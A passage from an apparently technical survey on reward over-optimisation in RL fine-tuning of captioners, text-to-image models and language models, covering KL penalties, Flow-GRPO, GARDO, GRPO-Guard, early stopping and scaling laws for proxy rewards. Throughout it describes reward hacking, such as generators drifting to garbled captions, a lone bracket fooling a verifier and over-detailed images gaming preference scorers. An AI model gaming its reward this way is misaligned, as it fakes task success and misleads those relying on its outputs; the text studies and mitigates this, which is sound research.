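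Limits are useful for the matching score too. Luo and colleagues' loss stops at zero, and Li and colleagues' ranks stop at about 0.5, so an extreme match cannot outweigh everything else. When a quality is essential, multiplying scores can work better than adding them. Multiplying the four average scores in Garg and colleagues' study gives 0.12 for the irrelevant replies and 0.32 for the final ones, a much wider gap than the one between 0.660 and 0.753. However, one mistaken score near zero would then wipe out the reward for a good output.

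The effect of a weight also depends on the training algorithm. With a KL penalty inside the reward, multiplying all the other terms by 50 changes the balance as much as dividing $\beta$ by 50. In GRPO, the overall scale of the reward cancels out, but the ratio between its terms still matters. In Pappone and colleagues' set-up, a group in which every answer is correct and well formatted gets its whole signal from the cosine, while a group with one wrong answer gets much of its signal from correctness. The cosine therefore gains influence as the model improves, even though its weight stays the same.

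The best way to choose the weight $\lambda$ is to try a few values in short runs. Luo and colleagues found that any $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.2 gave similar improvements on automatic measures, so the first values can probably be far apart, such as 0.3, 1 and 3. When they used log-likelihood instead of CIDEr, a small $\lambda$ seemed to leave training stuck, and raising it made the captions abruptly less fluent. If that happens, replacing the second term is likely to help more than adjusting the weight. Comparing the runs requires looking at their outputs, because the total reward is calculated differently at each weight.

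## Keeping the generator close to its starting point

A grammar term or a repetition penalty covers a flaw that someone has already noticed. A KL penalty needs no list of flaws, because it discourages any output that has become much more common than it was under the reference model. With the penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[s(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

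### The optimum under a KL penalty

Both terms are averages over the generator's outputs, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[s(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The quantity in brackets acts as a new reward. An output that has become ten times more common loses 2.3β, and one that has become ten times rarer gains the same amount. Unlike the frozen score, this reward depends on the generator's parameters, which adds an extra term to the policy gradient. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues show in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that this term averages to zero, so the usual policy gradient still works.

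To find the best possible generator, define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $s=\beta\log\pi^*-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the score cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

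The first term does not depend on the generator. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, which extends the result to multi-step generators.

Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\exp\left(\frac{s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

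If $y_2$ is the highest-scoring output, the difference in scores is negative for every other output, so as $\beta$ approaches zero the exponential goes to zero and all the probability moves to $y_2$. If several outputs tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, even a perfect scorer would lead to a generator that always produces the same output, which they call distribution collapse. That may be acceptable for captions, where a user often needs only one, but an image generator that produces the same picture every time is much less useful.

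### The three captions under different penalties

For the frisbee example, the formula gives these optima:

| β | A (vague) | B (precise) | C (garbled) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.662 | 0.673 |
| 0.2 | 0.408 | 0.561 | 0.030 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.686 | 0.079 | 0.33 | 0.727 | 0.698 |
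| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.628 | 0.324 | 1.30 | 0.791 | 0.564 |
| 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.979 | 4.43 | 0.897 | 0.115 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, even where true quality falls. The best setting is about 0.13, where true quality reaches 0.702. Below 0.041, the garbled caption is more common than the precise one.

The penalty holds C back only because C was rare in the reference model's output. If the reference model had produced C once in 100,000 attempts instead of once in 100, C would not overtake B until $\beta$ fell below 0.014. The penalty also holds back B, the real improvement, so the best true quality in this example is far below B's 0.80.

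### The Bayesian reading

The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor $e^{s/\beta}$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this explains the penalty better than treating it as a fix added to reinforcement learning. In their view, the experimenter first decides what distribution the generator should have, and training is one way to approximate it. Another is to sample from the reference model and keep or discard outputs according to their scores. The value of $\beta$ sets how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update, in contrast to treating the observation as absolute truth.

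This reading helps with verifiers that output 0 or 1. All accepted answers have the same score, so they keep their relative proportions however small $\beta$ is. Suppose the generator answers a question correctly half the time, and once in 100,000 attempts it outputs a lone "{" that the verifier wrongly accepts. At the penalised optimum, right answers still outnumber the bracket 50,000 to 1. But on a question it gets right once in a million attempts, the bracket starts out ten times as common as a right answer and remains so at the optimum. Huang and colleagues' generator, which learned to output the bracket, was trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in its objective preserved the proportions even on easier questions.

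Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. The view also treats the score as evidence about which outputs are good, and this evidence is misleading when the scorer rates garbled text above readable text.

### When the score is an ideal contrastive one

For one kind of score, theory does suggest a value of $\beta$. An ideal contrastive score equals $\log\big(p(y|x)/p(y)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the image and cancels in $Z$. Suppose the reference model is unconditional, meaning that it has learned how often people write each caption but does not see the image. With $\beta=1$ the optimum is

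$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto p(y)\,\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}=p(y|x)$$

This is exactly the distribution of captions that people write for the image. ESPER comes close to this case because it starts from a text model trained on captions without their images.

Most captioners have already learned from images and captions together, so their reference model is closer to $p(y|x)$. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\frac{p(y|x)^2}{p(y)}\propto p(y)\,p(x|y)^2$$

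The square means the image's evidence counts twice, once through the reference model and once through the score. In the earlier example, people write "a dog outdoors" for the beach photograph 100 times as often as the precise caption. The precise caption's contrastive ratio is 1,000 times higher, so at this optimum the generator produces it ten times as often as the vague one. The experimenter may want this preference for precise captions, but it no longer matches how people write.

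The generator stays fluent at $\beta=1$ because, if a scrambled caption and a precise one have the same contrastive ratio, a scrambled caption that is a million times less likely under the reference model stays a million times less likely after training. If an extra keyword makes the scrambled caption's ratio ten times higher, it becomes more likely than the precise one once $\beta$ falls below 1/6.

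These values apply to a score on the logarithmic scale. With CLIP's learned scale of about 100, $\beta=1$ corresponds to 0.01 for a raw cosine and 0.025 for CLIPScore. If the proxy scores in the frisbee example were CLIPScores, a $\beta$ of 0.025 would give the garbled caption 91% of the probability. The theoretical value therefore does not protect against garbled text that the reference model occasionally produces and the scorer overrates.

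### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on image generation in their work on Flow-GRPO. Each step of their sampler draws from a Gaussian whose width is fixed, so the KL divergence between the current and reference models has a simple form. For each step it is proportional to the squared difference between the two models' predicted velocities:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\big(2t+(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2\big)^2\,\Delta t}{8\,t^2\,\sigma_t^2}\;\lVert v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2$$

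where $\Delta t$ is the size of the step. They trained the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on three rewards: GenEval's checks of objects and positions, accuracy at rendering text, and PickScore. They set $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text and to 0.01 for PickScore. They also measured image quality on a separate set of varied prompts, using scorers that included DeQA, which rates distortion and damaged texture, and ImageReward.

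| Reward (score before training) | KL penalty | Score after training | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval (0.63) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval (0.63) | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy (0.59) | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy (0.59) | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (21.72) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
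| PickScore (21.72) | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval, the penalty preserved nearly all of the image quality without lowering the final reward. GenEval's reward depends on which objects are present and where, so an ugly image and an attractive one can score the same. The penalty favours the one the original model was more likely to generate.

With PickScore as the reward, the quality scores stayed high even without the penalty, probably because PickScore measures much the same things. But the images converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty prevented this collapse. Scores that rate one image at a time cannot detect it, because each picture may look fine on its own.

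*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) independently tested the released GenEval models on 553 prompts, with 32 images per prompt. Under a stricter rule for counting an image as correct, the success rate was 91% with the penalty and 92% without it. Without the penalty, the images shared a pale background, and the success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one for the penalised model. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded 28% of the time, the penalised model 84% and the unpenalised model 3%.

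The penalty also preserved some of the original model's behaviour. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the object detector classifies as a teddy bear, so the image fails the reward's check. The model trained with the penalty still draws the toy, while the one trained without it draws an animal and always passes. It is debatable whether drawing an animal is an improvement, since a purple toy bear is a reasonable answer to the prompt.

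Even with the penalty, the variety among images for the same prompt fell by a third. Zhang and Liu point out that part of this drop comes from the model producing more correct images, because incorrect images are varied. Variety fell most for prompts about spatial relations, where the model tended to use one stereotyped layout.

### The cost in training time

Liu, Liu and colleagues report that the penalty slows early training and that reaching the same reward as an unpenalised run takes longer. They also saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts despite the penalty. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures the slowdown with DiffusionNFT, the training method that adds noise to finished images and reconstructs the high-scoring ones. After 400 steps, GenEval accuracy was 0.94 without a penalty and 0.72 with one. The penalised run needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90.

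Some researchers therefore leave the penalty out. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, dropped it from most of their experiments because it slowed training. They kept it for GenEval, with a small $\beta$ of 0.001, because training without it degraded or collapsed. In their tests, Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 without the penalty and 0.97 with it, and their own method scored 0.94 and 0.97. For PickScore and another preference scorer, they reported higher rewards without a penalty but acknowledged that the images often contained excessive detail, which they described as a way to hack the scorer. Their results support the claim that the penalty slows training, but rewards alone cannot show that omitting it was harmless.

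Another concern is that the penalty prevents a generator from learning anything new. In a counting test by He, Ye and colleagues, models trained on prompts for one to nine objects had to draw ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, the success rate was 28% with no penalty, 27% with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 9% with $\beta$ at 0.04, so only the stronger penalty greatly reduced success in this test.

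But Zhang and Liu found that the penalised Flow-GRPO model learned to do things that the original model almost never did. The original model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The penalised model succeeded on these prompts 93% of the time. Under a KL penalty, a large enough gain in reward can make a very rare output common, although outputs that were impossible for the original model remain impossible.

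The right penalty strength depends on the training method as well as the task. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) finds that a stronger penalty preserves more variety but reduces alignment with prompts and preferences, and that its method needs a weaker penalty than Flow-GRPO does.

GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation of the group's scores but does not divide the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a nominal $\beta$ of 0.04 acts roughly like 0.004 on the raw scores. As the scores in a group become more alike, the penalty gets weaker relative to the reward, even though $\beta$ stays the same.

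### Other ways to preserve variety

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes the loss of variety because it always pushes towards a single outcome. It argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the output's probability, so that the generator produces outputs in proportion to their rewards. This would preserve variety in the frisbee example, but it would give the garbled caption 40% of the probability because its score is the highest.

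Another option is to swap the two distributions in the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the generator's own outputs, so it discourages outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. Liu, He and Li describe a method called DDRL that averages over real training data instead, which discourages the generator from ceasing to produce kinds of images that the data contain. This should protect variety more directly. However, it penalises new kinds of nonsense only indirectly, when they take probability away from realistic images.

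### GARDO: penalising only doubtful images

He, Ye and colleagues designed GARDO to avoid the slowdown. They reason that the penalty is useful only where the proxy reward is wrong. In the frisbee example, applying a penalty with $\beta=0.2$ to the garbled caption alone would keep that caption's share just under 1%, and nearly all the rest would go to the precise caption. True quality would reach 0.79, above the 0.702 that an ordinary penalty can achieve.

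In practice, nobody knows which scores are wrong, so GARDO measures how much the proxy reward disagrees with two other scorers, an aesthetic rating model and ImageReward. For each image, it calculates the share of other images in the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on the other two scorers. If the proxy reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the others gets a value of 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the images with the highest values, initially the top 10%. It raises the penalized share by a tenth when average disagreement exceeds its highest level in the last 20 rounds, and lowers it by a tenth when average disagreement falls below its lowest level in those rounds.

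GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL term passes 0.0001, or after 100 training steps at the latest. Finally, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which favours good images that look different from the others.

The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a preference scorer that had no role in training.

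| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as much as the unpenalised run and avoided most of the damage to image quality, although the ordinary penalty still had the best HPSv3 score. The run with the ordinary penalty also left out the division by the standard deviation, but that change alone made little difference (0.94 on GenEval and 6.91 on HPSv3 without a penalty). GARDO's results on ImageReward and the aesthetic model are weaker evidence, because GARDO used these two scorers to choose which images to penalise. Images that all three scorers wrongly rate highly would also escape the penalty.

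Replacing the reference model repeatedly risks letting the generator drift far from the original model. According to the optimum formula, if training reaches the optimum before each replacement, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{s/\beta}$ again, so $n$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.2$ would therefore lead to the last row of the caption table, where the garbled caption has 98% of the probability. GARDO replaces the reference model long before training reaches the optimum, so the generator drifts more slowly, but nothing limits its total distance from the original model.

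A longer run gives slight evidence of this. Between 600 and 1,400 steps of training on text accuracy, GARDO's accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and its variety score from 21.60 to 21.03. Both declines were small and left the scores close to the original model's.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* also adapts the KL penalty during training. This reduced the white backgrounds that DiffusionNFT otherwise learned to produce, while rewards stayed high.

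### GRPO-Guard: clipping that never takes effect

The clipping in PPO and GRPO is meant to limit each update even without a KL penalty. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that half of this mechanism does not work in Flow-GRPO. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the old and new means of a denoising step, and $\epsilon$ is the random noise that the sampler drew, the probability ratio $\rho$ satisfies

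$$\log\rho=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The noise term averages to zero and the other term is never positive, so the ratio's logarithm is below zero on average and a typical ratio is below 1. Images with a positive advantage stop contributing only when their ratio rises above the upper limit. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the share of ratios above that limit stayed at zero throughout training, so the generator could keep moving towards high-scoring images without restraint. The lower limit took effect almost entirely in the final denoising step.

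Gradient size also varied about 20-fold between denoising steps, so a few steps dominated training. GRPO-Guard adds back the missing average, rescales the logarithm so that its spread is similar at every step, and reweights the steps. This reduced the variation to about 2.5-fold.

The results below compare training with and without GRPO-Guard, at similar proxy rewards and with no KL penalty. The gold score is the average from three preference scorers, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

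| Model and reward | Gold score, ordinary clipping | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text accuracy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux, GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux, text accuracy | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The correction helped in every case and removed the damage entirely in both Flux runs, but on GenEval with Stable Diffusion it recovered less than a third of the loss. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot eliminate hacking caused by flaws in the reward model. The PickScore row also shows that the gold score can rise when images have obvious defects. It rose even with ordinary clipping, although the faces in those images were nearly identical across random seeds and the bodies were distorted.

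### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to stop training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen value. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early, citing Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude the opposite for image generation, because their penalised model matched the unpenalised one's reward without losing image quality.

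The two results may differ because the rewards are different. GenEval's reward doesn't measure most aspects of image quality, so a generator can reach full reward without degrading its images, and the penalty steers it towards that outcome. Stopping early would also protect the images, but it would give up some of the reward. The penalty doesn't have this advantage over stopping early when the flaw itself raises the score, as with the garbled caption.

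In that case, stopping early can work better than a KL penalty. During the exact updates described earlier, the generator reaches a point where the precise caption has about 99% of the probability, with a KL divergence of 0.90, a proxy reward of 0.75 and a true quality of 0.80. The penalised optimum with the same KL divergence, at a $\beta$ of about 0.06, has a higher proxy reward of 0.77 but a true quality of only 0.63, because the garbled caption already has 22% of the probability. Policy-gradient training is slow to reinforce outputs that it rarely samples, so stopping early can end training before the garbled caption becomes likely. The advantage would shrink if the precise and garbled captions shared parameters, as they would in a real generator.

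A limit on KL divergence restricts how much more likely any output can become, regardless of the scorer. If the divergence is at most 1, an output whose starting probability was 1% cannot exceed about 36%. For an output to go from one in 100,000 to 50%, the divergence must be at least 5. But long texts can reach such values through many small changes, since an average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. The average over prompts can also be low when a few prompts have large changes. If the divergence is 5 on one prompt in ten and zero on the others, the average is only 0.5.

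## How far a proxy reward can be optimised before quality falls

Choosing the strength of a KL penalty or the threshold for a stopping rule requires knowing how true quality changes as KL divergence grows. Researchers have measured this in some detail for language models trained against scorers that learned from preferences. Frozen matching models have only scattered results, so it is necessary to work out which of the language-model findings carry over.

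### Measuring with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues designed the experiment that most later work copies. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It scored pairs of answers from a language model, and they labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. As KL divergence from the starting generator grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

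The gold model makes it easy to score huge numbers of outputs, but the experiment doesn't measure how far the gold model's scores differ from people's judgements. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture. If they share some errors, the experiment understates how badly a proxy can fail.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ involves no training, so its KL divergence can be calculated. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. If no two outputs tie, the divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

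$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula gives 0.64 for 4 samples, 3.2 for 64, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. It does not depend on the scorer, so it applies equally to CLIP and to a preference model.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound when the same output can come up more than once, though many papers treat it as exact. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the frisbee example, best-of-64 has a divergence of 1.99, not 3.17. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. When $\delta$ is one in a million, this limit is 0.02 for 100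 samples and 2 for 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold reward over the starting generator:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

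KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so taking its square root makes $d$ behave like a distance. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer and the optimisation method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the gold reward gains from optimisation at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero:

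$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper's appendix gives the peak gold score as $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-$n$ reaches with about 150 samples. The gain falls to zero at $d=4$, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. So best-of-$n$ with this scorer could waste many samples past the peak but would hardly ever do worse than no selection at all. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

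For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward formula cannot be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. It describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model is also flawed.

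### What moves the peak

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no proxy did much better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference.

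The size of the generator mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers and gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, so a KL budget found with one method does not suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

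Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, in runs where the generator and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This fits the theory, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence, but not necessarily the highest quality. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

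Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate scorer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the generator's summaries to human ones. With a loose KL constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then declined. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, so the general pattern is better established than either exact curve.

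In those experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant. These methods use one network as both generator and implicit scorer, so the larger model may have been more resistant because it was a better scorer. That would be consistent with the earlier study, in which generator size had only a small effect.

### How much more preference data buys

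Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Let $K$ be the KL budget and $M$ the number of comparisons. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain in average true reward is at most

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

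where $p$ is the share of all possible outputs that would be relevant to a given prompt. Apart from constants, the gain grows as the square root of $K$ or $\log M$, whichever is smaller.

The proof has one part for each limit. The part about the KL budget uses a standard inequality, which holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big]$$

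Here $Q$ is the reference model, $P$ is the optimised generator, and $f$ is $t$ times the amount by which an output's true reward exceeds the average. If rewards are normally distributed, the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $t$ to minimise the right-hand side gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs and carry no information about any others, so choosing an output that was not compared gains nothing on average. The generator can therefore do no better than pick the best compared output that suits the prompt, and there are at most about $2pM$ of these. The highest of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which gives the limit.

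Aouad and colleagues also show that a generator can get close to the upper bound. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs gives their full ranking, and choosing from the top of that ranking achieves the same growth rate as the bound, with a smaller constant.

Extra data raises the ceiling only slightly because of the logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, but multiplies the ceiling by only about 1.4. Raising it by the same factor again would take a trillion comparisons. The first increase is larger if few outputs suit each prompt: with $p$ at 0.01, the factor is about 1.8.

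The formula also suggests where to cap the KL divergence. With 100,000 comparisons and $p$ near 1, the number of comparisons becomes the limiting factor at a KL divergence of about 12, and going further cannot raise the upper bound on true reward. True reward would level off if the proxy made the best possible use of the comparisons, so the theorem does not predict a fall.

### Testing the data formula

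Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-$n$ with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. With noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Reweighting the sampled answers to imitate the KL-penalised optimum gave almost the same fit. With noise that changed a third of the labels, the line explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

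The fit is only weak evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$, because the two are nearly proportional over this range. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance, against 99.2% for the square root, and with noisy labels the $\log M$ line did slightly better. The noise-free results for the two larger proxies favour the square root. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which explained only 57% and 80% for the smallest proxy. The fitted lines also have a free intercept, so they support the shape of the law more than the exact factor of 1.4.

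The experiment increased the data only by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so it does not show what more comparisons per prompt would do. It also did not train the generator or use human judges. Finding each peak required the gold reward, which someone with only a proxy would not have.

### Selecting for errors

Any selection by an imperfect score partly selects for errors. Suppose the proxy score $U$ is the true quality $V$ plus an independent error $Z$ that averages zero, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an output with score $u$:

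$$\mathbb{E}[V\,|\,U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error are independent and vary equally, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point above average in quality. The proxy overstates the gain, but quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind cannot explain why the gold reward falls.

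Quality falls only if the scorer's errors depend on the output. Gao and colleagues suggest an example in which longer answers are better throughout the scorer's training data. The scorer learns to reward length, and the generator then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. In the frisbee example, the generator piles up relevant words instead of adding length.

*Correlated Proxies* describes this as a breakdown of correlation. The proxy and the true reward agree on the reference model's outputs but stop agreeing once the generator has optimised the proxy. In the example with three captions, the correlation between proxy score and true quality is 0.66 before training and −0.86 at the penalised optimum with $\beta=0.05$, where the garbled caption makes up about a third of the output.

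### Heavy-tailed errors

How far a proxy reward can be optimised also depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a generator can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence if scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that the reward's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A generator that raises their share to 1% adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead raises the share of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000, it gains as much with a divergence of 0.0003. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes. With an exponential tail, $e^{-x}$, raising the share of errors above 1,000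 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They tested two reward models on tens of thousands of texts and found mostly light tails. A direct search found some high-scoring strings, but the best was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that over-optimisation in practice probably comes from errors that depend on quality.

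Even a scorer whose errors average zero at every level of quality can fail in this way. In one example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer is exact except on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Among outputs that score above 6, those from this middle range outnumber those with true quality above 6 by about a million to one. Raising the threshold further doesn't help, because nearly everything that passes still has a quality of at most 1.

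The heavy-tail failure cannot happen with a bounded score such as a cosine. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 can move the average by at most 0.1. The same limit applies to true quality measured on that scale, so it cannot collapse while the divergence is tiny. Unbounded scores, such as raw logits or log-likelihoods, lack this protection. At larger divergences, optimising a bounded score can still ruin the captions, as happens with the frisbee scorer.

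### Why a perfect ranking is not enough

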